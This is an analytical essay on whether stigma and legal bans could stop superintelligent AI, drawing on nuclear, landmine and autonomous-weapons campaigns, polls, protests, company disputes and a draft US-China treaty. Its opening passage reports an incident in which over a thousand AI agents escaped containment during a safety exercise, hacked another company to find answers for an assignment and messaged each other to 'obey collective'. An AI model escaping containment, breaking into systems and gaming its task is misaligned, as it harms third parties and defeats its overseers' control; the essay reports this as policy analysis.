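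Accidents with existing AI partly make up for the lack of victims. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers for an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which also quotes messages the agents sent each other, including "We should obey collective".

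These messages are unsettling, and campaigners are right to publicize them. But they came from systems well short of superintelligence, and an accident that discredits a careless company may not discredit its goal. OpenAI can also respond with better security, and Rosert and Sauer warned opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on faults that engineers might fix.

The research that might lead to superintelligence also yields products people want. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". Landmines have almost no civilian uses, so their opponents never had to explain which research they approved of.

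### Banning a result, a training scale or a kind of research

A ban on the result is the easiest to explain, because most people can understand a rule against building machines that could overpower humanity. But they would have trouble telling when somebody had broken it. Whether a system beats humans at most tasks depends on which humans and which tasks. AI already outperforms most people at many mental tasks, so it could cross that line gradually, without a moment that everyone noticed. The ability to disempower humanity is more obviously objectionable, but nobody can safely test for it in full. A developer might also discover only after training that it had built something the ban forbids.

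The list of precursor traits is meant to catch such systems earlier, but it may catch too much. The sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, which criticizes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already developed, which seems right given what the sponsors said. Whether a system "greatly" accelerates research is debatable, but a system that automates research has the trait anyway. People are unlikely to be shocked by a category that includes software they use at work.

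A limit on training scale is much clearer. Inspectors could in principle check compliance with a numerical limit, and large data centers are hard to hide because, as Miotti notes, they use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Governments have also set numerical limits on weapons they had not yet built. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships and their guns, and Finke considers it a relative success, although several members later violated it.

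But exceeding a compute limit of 10²⁵ operations would be more like speeding, illegal but hardly shameful. The limit would also go out of date. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a fixed limit, and Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could be too small to monitor.

People do recognize data centers, and Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose them. The draft bill that quoted the 2025 statement would have stopped new construction. But data centers also run ordinary services that most of these campaigns want to keep, so hostility to them is not a norm against superintelligence.

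The third option is to ban a kind of research. In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it might win some Republican support. According to Reason, his larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

Handing the development of AI over to AI is probably the best target for stigma, because people choose to do it. Campaigners could condemn companies for it in simple terms, and nobody would need to recognize a superintelligence. One kind of research can be stigmatized without discrediting the rest of its field. In 2018 scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, but other work on gene editing continued.

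Creating a baby, however, is a single event, whereas research can be automated by degrees. A programmer who uses AI to write code for an AI company has already taken a small step toward this. The work also happens in private. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have introduced a House bill that would monitor self-improving systems but not ban them. Whitesides's office warned in its announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the companies' most advanced systems "are not always the ones the public sees". Unless the law required disclosure, the public might hear of a violation only from an employee.

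### Bans that can end

Unlike the nuclear ban, the prohibitions that the 2025 statement and PauseAI call for could one day be lifted. Finke's July 2026 paper, on how such an agreement should end, reviews arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none has specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly regulate how an unhappy member can leave. The nuclear ban treaty has unlimited duration, and a member at war cannot leave until the war is over.

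Finke judges possible conditions for loosening an AI agreement mainly by how well they track the danger, but also by how much freedom they leave governments, how easily others can verify them and whether earlier treaties used them successfully. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but its expiry wouldn't show that AI was safe, and companies could spend the time preparing to race ahead afterward. A council of experts could track the danger better, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by its judgment. The 2025 statement also relies on expert judgment, and adds public support as a second condition.

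Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If extraordinary events occurred, such as an outsider catching up, a member could leave on four months' notice. The notice is short because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months.

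Finke's plan shifts the burden of proof from developers to supporters of the ban. The 2025 statement would keep the ban in place until developers have convinced scientists and the public, whereas under Finke's plan it can lapse because governments fail to agree. Governments may find the plan more acceptable, but it would stigmatize superintelligence less, since it is hard to present something as shameful if it may become legal on a known date.

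A conditional ban could stigmatize companies for building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, even if building it may later be permitted. Similarly, drunk driving is a disgrace in many countries, although driving is not. Companies might find a conditional ban easier to accept than a permanent one, because they would only have to agree that recklessness is wrong. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders has pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said they would stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their ability to make it safe.

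The drawback of a conditional ban is that every developer can claim to be careful, much as Austria's leaders claimed in 2000 to be good democrats. No test shows whether a superintelligence would be safe in the way a breath test shows whether a driver is drunk. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition, whatever its purpose, while others might try to prolong the ban after the danger had passed. The nuclear ban treaty avoids such arguments because no condition could make a member's arsenal acceptable.

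Another problem with the Act's pause is that it would end with the government chartering some companies to build advanced AI, creating a class of permitted owners like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Act's permanent ban on superintelligence avoids this, but it loses potential allies. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that a pause of several years might be necessary but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supported the bill, called a ban on development positive "for the foreseeable future" rather than forever.

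Even a permanent ban might not last. A later Congress could repeal the Act. A treaty with no exit clause would be harder to leave, but Finke thinks a member might cite a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider came close to building more advanced AI. Ukraine used that argument in 2025 to suspend its obligations under the landmine treaty.

### The fight over the word

In September 2026 Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The White House and major technology companies are now replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", according to Kyrylenko's *From AI to “Super Intelligence”* (2026). An executive order told federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Sanders and Casar bill has its own definitions, so the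 renaming would not change what the bill prohibits.

Calling AI "Super Intelligence" changes how the campaigns sound. Few people read the definitions in a bill, and someone who hears officials use that name for every chatbot may take "ban superintelligence" as a demand to ban chatbots. Opponents of nuclear weapons would have had a similar problem if governments had started calling power stations and X-ray machines "nuclear weapons". Trump explained the new name in the same week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, but his stated reason had nothing to do with them.

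"Superintelligence" was already a boast before the government adopted the word. Sam Altman has described OpenAI as first and foremost "a superintelligence research company." Campaigners were trying to turn the word into a warning, but officials now use it with pride too, which is the opposite of what the first premise of stigma requires.

The new name could still backfire on the industry. People who distrust AI may find "Super Intelligence" more threatening than the old term, and any future accident will be associated with that name. Campaigners can also use other words. Casar has called for a ban on "AI systems too powerful to control", a phrase that is easier to understand than "RSI" and does not depend on what the government calls its software.

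### Whether prevention is easier than disarmament

Campaigners can respond to many of these difficulties by arguing that prevention is less demanding for governments than disarmament. No country or alliance relies on superintelligence for its defense. Nuclear-armed states would have to give up weapons that they think protect them, whereas holdouts from a superintelligence ban would only have to refrain from building it. A preventive ban worked for blinding lasers, which armies did not need, but the leading AI companies plainly want superintelligence.

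They have also committed large sums to more powerful AI. Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). ICAN counted $748 billion of investment in nuclear weapons between 2017 and 2019. The figures measure different things, but they suggest the financial interests are at least comparable.

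Most of this money does not depend on superintelligence itself. The same computers serve today's customers, and a company could keep selling its existing products if superintelligence were banned. But investors are also paying for continued progress, which limits on training or self-improvement would slow much sooner. The argument that nobody depends on superintelligence yet is therefore strongest for a ban on superintelligence itself, which is the hardest to verify, and weaker for limits that would take effect early enough to help prevent it.

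Some of the Act's prohibitions would go beyond prevention and apply to systems that already exist, if its sponsors are right that today's models have precursor traits. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A company ordered to do either would have to give up something it had built and was perhaps already selling, much as states would have to give up their warheads under the nuclear ban treaty.

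## Which governments and companies would feel the pressure

Stigma hurts a government or company only if the people who disapprove can withhold something it needs, such as votes or money. Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, so ICAN could influence the arsenals only indirectly, through politicians, allies and banks. Private companies lead AI development, and they recruit, sell and raise money in public, which should make them easier to stigmatize than a nuclear-armed state. But Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026, one day after prominent scientists publicly called it unsafe.

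### Six channels of pressure

| Who could object | US government | Chinese government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | National elections every two years | No competitive national elections | Matter only through the laws that politicians pass |
| Allies | Host its forces and share intelligence | Few formal allies | Suppliers and business partners play a similar role |
| Staff | Officials can resign and criticize it | Officials risk punishment if they do | Researchers can easily find other jobs |
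| Investors | Little influence on AI policy | Little influence on AI policy | Companies need enormous sums for computing |
| Customers | None | None | Can buy from a competitor |
| Courts | Judges can overrule it | The Communist Party controls the courts | Opponents can sue for damages or to stop development |

The last column describes American companies. Chinese developers have customers and investors too, but their government can shield them from critics at home.

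*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults hold that view and that 67 percent disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September 2026 (Associated Press), but in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg). According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to decide votes in the midterm elections outside some local races and ballot measures, and a government can keep an unpopular policy for a long time if few people vote on it.

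Some of the pressure comes from people who work on national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 of these practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Most thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was already at or above the level they found acceptable, and they tended to favor caution over speed. According to the foreword, this judgment has not been enough to make their institutions act.

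### Polls on autonomous weapons

Public opinion on autonomous weapons depends heavily on how pollsters describe them. In a December 2020 Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, 62 percent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, and the sample represented the general population in only 18 of the countries.

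*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found less hostility. For the study, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026 to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale of one to seven. The use closest to a killer robot, a defense system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. The word "defense" probably raised its ratings, and Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to matter more for an offensive weapon.

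The researchers also found, to their surprise, that people who thought AI was risky were slightly more likely to support military uses of it. They suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their own country needs to have. If so, campaigners who frighten the public about AI may increase support for its military use.

Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of using autonomous weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* also found the most support in China, in an experiment that covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. But information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets had similar effects in all four countries, so the Chinese public does not seem immune to the campaign's arguments, though it has fewer ways to act on them.

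### Polls on superintelligence

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the research and polling group AI Policy Institute, shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. In an online poll in June, the institute asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. One option was to bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

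In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This is close to what the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. Republicans were as likely to agree as Democrats. But the question offered no competing policy, and people answering surveys tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

Support varies as widely in other polls. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave US adults four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support that month for a bill stricter than the ban that won 21 percent in June.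 Public attention to AI risk had grown since June, but differences in the questions probably explain more of the gap. In October, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Given these results, a developer can easily escape pressure for a ban by accepting mandatory safety standards. Most voters prefer that policy, and it lets the developer keep building more powerful AI.

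### Whether support survives competition

Opponents of a ban expect people to change their minds once they hear that a rival is building the technology. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) defended an experiment in which Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when the weapons seemed more necessary. Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found widespread opposition to the weapons, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that the experiment tested only conditions favorable to them, such as saving soldiers' lives. It left out civilian deaths and malfunctions, which people had told Carpenter would make them more opposed.

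Later polls support Horowitz on the narrow point. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent against. The pollster Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

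People can want to match a rival and also want a treaty that binds both sides. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, tested the two separately. Hearing that rivals or allies were already developing autonomous weapons made respondents more supportive of the weapons, but competition from other countries did not change their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

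In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested support for a treaty more directly. It gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides, including that a treaty could give the upper hand to enemies who use the weapons. Between 60 and 64 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74 percent still wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Support was down from 81 percent in 2024, but a large majority still favored a treaty after hearing the argument about enemies.

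Reminders of China change Americans' views on AI in general less than politicians seem to assume. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points after respondents considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but only to 33 percent. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80 percent would keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Americans hold these views even though, in a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), three times as many thought China was more advanced in AI as thought the United States was.

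Distrust is a bigger problem for a treaty. A poll by America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. People can support a treaty in principle and still oppose their own country going first.

### What earlier protests achieved

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) asked whether protesters had ever helped stop a technology that companies or governments badly wanted. For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protests had added to the probability of the outcome.

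| Outcome | Estimated effect of protests |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts stronger climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Harvard cancels SCoPEx, a test of spraying particles to cool the Earth | 30–60 |
| European countries stop approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan moves toward a nuclear freeze in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Scientists cancel SPICE, a similar cooling experiment | 10–30 |
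| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Governments first ban CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties follow Reagan's shift | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |
| Governments tighten international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison concludes that geopolitical incentives are not overriding, but the cases support this only weakly. Apart from Reagan's change of position, none of the estimates for nuclear weapons or international agreements exceeds 15 points. Sweden saw limited deterrent value in a small arsenal, and American money and technical help were important in Kazakhstan. Protesters did best against targets that depended on public approval, such as a university or an elected government setting domestic policy.

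The campaign against genetically modified crops is the most encouraging precedent for opponents of AI companies. Powerful firms expected large profits, and no disaster had shown the crops to be dangerous. Public opinion still turned against the crops within about three years, helped by unrelated scares over mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep. Protesters talked more about injustice than about risk, with slogans such as "Monsatan" for the company Monsanto. But shoppers could easily avoid modified food. Harrison notes that companies have no obvious substitute for their most advanced AI models, whereas the chemical company DuPont could profit from replacing CFCs.

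The estimates are rough personal judgments by Harrison, who spent only two to four hours on most of the cases and had taken part in AI protests. Harrison also looked for cases where protests might have been influential, so the list cannot show how often protests fail.

### Pressure on AI companies in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October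 8 Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

Superintelligence has no victims who can testify, but former employees can partly fill that role by describing what companies do in private. A few resignations, however, do little to deprive companies of labor. To do that, resignations would need to spread to people the companies could not replace.

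The Center for AI Safety then organized a public statement, released on November 18, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By the organizers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

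Anthropic went public the next day. It sold about $81 billion of shares, and the price rose 17 percent by the close, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it.

A statement could not change many investors' plans in one day, and people who thought Anthropic unsafe may not have considered buying anyway. But stigma is supposed to make it harder or more expensive for its targets to raise money, and Anthropic found plenty of buyers. The sale may leave the company more exposed to pressure later, because a listed company has to disclose its risks and its shareholders can sue if it misleads them.

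Customers have not left the companies either, and people evidently buy useful products from companies they distrust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Courts could force a company to stop whether or not anyone felt ashamed. On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings. A company that calls its technology dangerous to seem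 responsible may therefore strengthen the legal case against it.

The nearest thing to a concession came on November 30, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had presented itself as cautious long before the statement, so the timing suggests but does not show that outside pressure played a part. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

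### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, Axios reported. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defense work.

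Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

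Public opinion favored Anthropic, but that did not stop the Pentagon from penalizing it. In a February 2026 poll described by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 47 percent said penalizing Anthropic was government overreach, and 29 percent said national security required it. In the same poll, 21 percent wanted to deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent supported researching but not deploying them.

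The theory behind the nuclear ban assumes that holdouts will suffer for keeping a weapon, but here a holdout government punished a company for trying to limit one. Other companies considering similar limits now have to weigh their reputation with staff and the public against the anger of a powerful customer. The appeals court's reasoning makes this worse, because a developer needs some influence over its models to enforce any limit on their use. Still, the designation did not ruin Anthropic, which held its record share sale while the ruling stood. Defying the Pentagon is financially possible for a company with many other customers, but probably not for one that depends on defense contracts.

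### A moral backlash

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that public disgust could slow AI more than formal regulation. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke moral outrage at everyone connected with the industry. He predicted that researchers would leave to escape the shame, investors would fear being tainted, and suppliers such as cloud providers and law firms would refuse to work with AI companies. Laws would then follow more easily because people would think the work was evil, as Miller believed had happened with chemical weapons and human cloning.

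Miller's account of how stigma could stop a technology is more complete than most that campaigners have offered. Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable because they were used to high status and could easily find other well-paid work. Three years later, much of the predicted hostility has arrived, but AI has not lost its funding or customers. Miller's prediction runs to 2043, so the rest of it may still come true.

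The main objection is that a moral campaign hardens its opponents. Miller's own examples support this. Miller wrote that academics in controversial fields had developed thick skins because only people who could tolerate hostility stayed. The same could happen at AI companies. If everyone who worries about safety follows Bengio's advice and leaves, the people who remain will be those least likely to slow down. Governments can also turn condemnation into a source of pride, as Cuba did. They could do this for AI developers by presenting them as patriots in a race with China.

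Campaigners also risk making the control of AI a partisan issue. Republicans and Democrats currently give almost the same answers when asked about controlling powerful AI. A campaign that called AI workers evil might attract one party's supporters and drive the other's away, especially if politicians from only one party led it. Protesters against genetically modified crops vilified Monsanto and won, but they mostly attacked the company rather than the thousands of people who worked there.

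### Open and closed societies

Nearly all of these channels work better in the United States than in China. Americans can vote against their government, resign from an AI company in public protest, or sue it. Critics of a ban therefore fear that stigma would restrain open societies but not closed ones. Williams raised the same worry about nuclear disarmament. The worry is more urgent for AI because Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow down.

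The objection is strongest for autonomous weapons. An army that gave them up could lose battles to one that had not, and Russia has shown little concern about its reputation in Geneva. A treaty binding both sides would solve this, but shame alone cannot make the side less exposed to it sign.

For superintelligence, supporters of a ban can make a better reply by appealing to self-interest, as Miotti and Browne do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a moratorium becomes each state's best strategy once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other stakes. Governments act on the harm they perceive, so the argument could work in Beijing without elections or a free press. However, fear rather than stigma would then restrain China. Miotti and Browne also concede that growing concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy.

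Harrison's study of protests compares AI with CFCs. The United States stood to gain about $3.5 trillion from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, at a cost of about $21 billion, so it had strong reason to act alone. Harrison thought that countries competing to build AI might likewise have reason to stop alone, because they might be in a "suicide race", but observed that they were not behaving as if they believed this.

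Even closed governments sometimes respond to disapproval. In 1989 a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned in Kazakhstan that year, and the test site closed two years later. But Mikhail Gorbachev had by then allowed far more public criticism than China's leaders do today. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after a worldwide outcry over the gene-edited babies he created, which suggests that its government sometimes cares what foreign experts think. However, it had much less to lose by punishing one scientist than it would by restraining its AI companies.

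Campaigners can also reply that pressure falls mainly on American companies because they are in the lead. Slowing them would delay the most advanced systems even if China did nothing. If current estimates of their lead are right, the delay would leave a few months to persuade the Chinese government to slow down too.

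## How many refusals a ban can survive

The number of refusals a ban can survive depends on how much harm one holdout can do alone. A ban on landmines does some good even if Russia, China and the United States ignore it, because every army that gives up mines lays fewer of them. According to campaigners who fear human extinction, though, a ban on superintelligence might do no lasting good if a single developer ignored it.

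### Harm from many holdouts and harm from one

The harm from landmines grows roughly with the number in the ground. Five countries, including Poland and Finland, have recently left the landmine treaty, but the 55 million mines its members have destroyed will not injure anyone.

Most of the harm from autonomous weapons would also grow with the number of armies using them, although the RAND war game suggested that just two armies relying on such weapons could start a war by accident.

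If eight of the nine nuclear-armed states disarmed, the ninth could still destroy another country's cities and kill millions of people. But it would have to use its weapons to do so, and no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Smaller arsenals would also limit the damage, so partial disarmament has some value.

Campaigners who fear extinction think a single refusal could defeat a ban on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt its development, warns in a post on countries that refuse to join that one reckless project outside an agreement could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger other countries as well as its maker's, and if it killed everyone, nobody could learn from the mistake. The fear of retaliation that restrains nuclear-armed states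 would not help, because a developer could cause the disaster without intending any harm.

Amodei (2026) disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make them very small. On that view, who keeps building AI matters more than whether anyone does, and a ban that only careful developers obeyed could increase the risks.

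Humanity could probably survive other dangers from advanced AI, such as mass unemployment and government surveillance. A ban that a few developers ignored might still reduce some of these dangers.

### An illustration with five developers

Suppose five developers could build superintelligence, and each has a 0.4 probability of continuing despite a ban. Suppose stigma then halves that probability to 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what real companies would do.

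Stigma reduces the average number of developers that continue from two (5 × 0.4) to one (5 × 0.2). If each caused a fixed amount of harm, stigma would halve the total harm.

If five developers decide independently and stigma halves each one's chance of continuing from 40 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one continues falls only from about 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵) to about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). To bring it down to 10 percent, stigma would have to cut each developer's chance of continuing to about 2 percent.

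Stigma could also affect some developers more than others. If it made three certain to stop but had no effect on the other two, an average of only 0.8 developers would continue, but there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. The two it didn't affect might also be the least careful. MIRI concedes that when only some countries join an agreement, the most responsible slow down while the reckless race ahead.

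A ban also has to hold every year. If the five developers chose each year whether to stop, with a 33 percent chance each time that all five would, the chance that they would all stop three years in a row would be less than 4 percent.

These calculations assume that developers decide independently. The odds improve if they copy one another, or if two of them control the chips that all five need and refuse to supply anyone once they stop.

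| Assumption | Chance that somebody continues, without stigma | With stigma |
|---|---|---|
| All five decide independently | 92% | 67% |
| Half the time all five follow one leader, and otherwise they decide independently | 66% | 44% |
| All five always follow one leader | 40% | 20% |
| Two developers control the chips, and either can supply everyone | 64% | 36% |
| Two developers each control an essential part of the chips, so everyone needs both | 16% | 4% |

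Copying is risky as well as helpful. If all five developers always follow one leader, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody continues, but in that case all five do. If developers copied only those that continued, the chance that somebody continued would stay at 67 percent, but all five would then be racing.

Real developers seem to copy both restraint and haste. Amodei says that rival companies nearly always become more interested in a responsible practice when new recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This is his own account of his company's influence, and he accepts that competition can also drive standards down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone stopped.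 In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both favored slowing down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

The actual supply of AI chips is closest to the last row of the table. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. A government that controlled one of these steps could hold up every developer. But developers already own many chips, which would keep working for years.

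### An agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that takes advantage of this narrow supply. The treaty would start with the United States and China, the two countries whose refusal would matter most, whereas the nuclear ban started with countries that had no nuclear weapons. It would rely on inspections and penalties instead of stigma.

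The AI treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* would prohibit training a system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. These limits are strict, since by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale.

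Software is hard to monitor, so inspectors would watch the hardware. Governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by checking sales records and electricity use, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips to tell whether developers were training new systems or just running old ones.

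The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and the treaty would no longer require anyone to monitor its training. A single advance can also bring a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

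Governments would enforce the research ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If countries or groups pursued superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

Anthony Aguirre noted in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving elsewhere. MIRI proposes making such moves unattractive. Members of its proposed agreement would refuse to sell chips to outsiders or buy their AI services, and could arrest researchers who went abroad to do banned work. Countries that joined would get access to other members' computers for approved uses, while outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out.

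All this assumes that American and Chinese leaders become frightened enough to sign, which Scher and colleagues admit they were not in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this objection in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Like Miotti and Browne, they rely on leaders' self-interest. They accept that some government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but they consider those odds far too optimistic. The plan therefore depends on persuading leaders of a prediction that experts disagree about.

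Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But it did build them despite international sanctions, and with superintelligence, building is the dangerous act. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as examples of how to treat holdouts. By MIRI's own reasoning, the world might not survive a failure like the one in North Korea if the holdout were building superintelligence.

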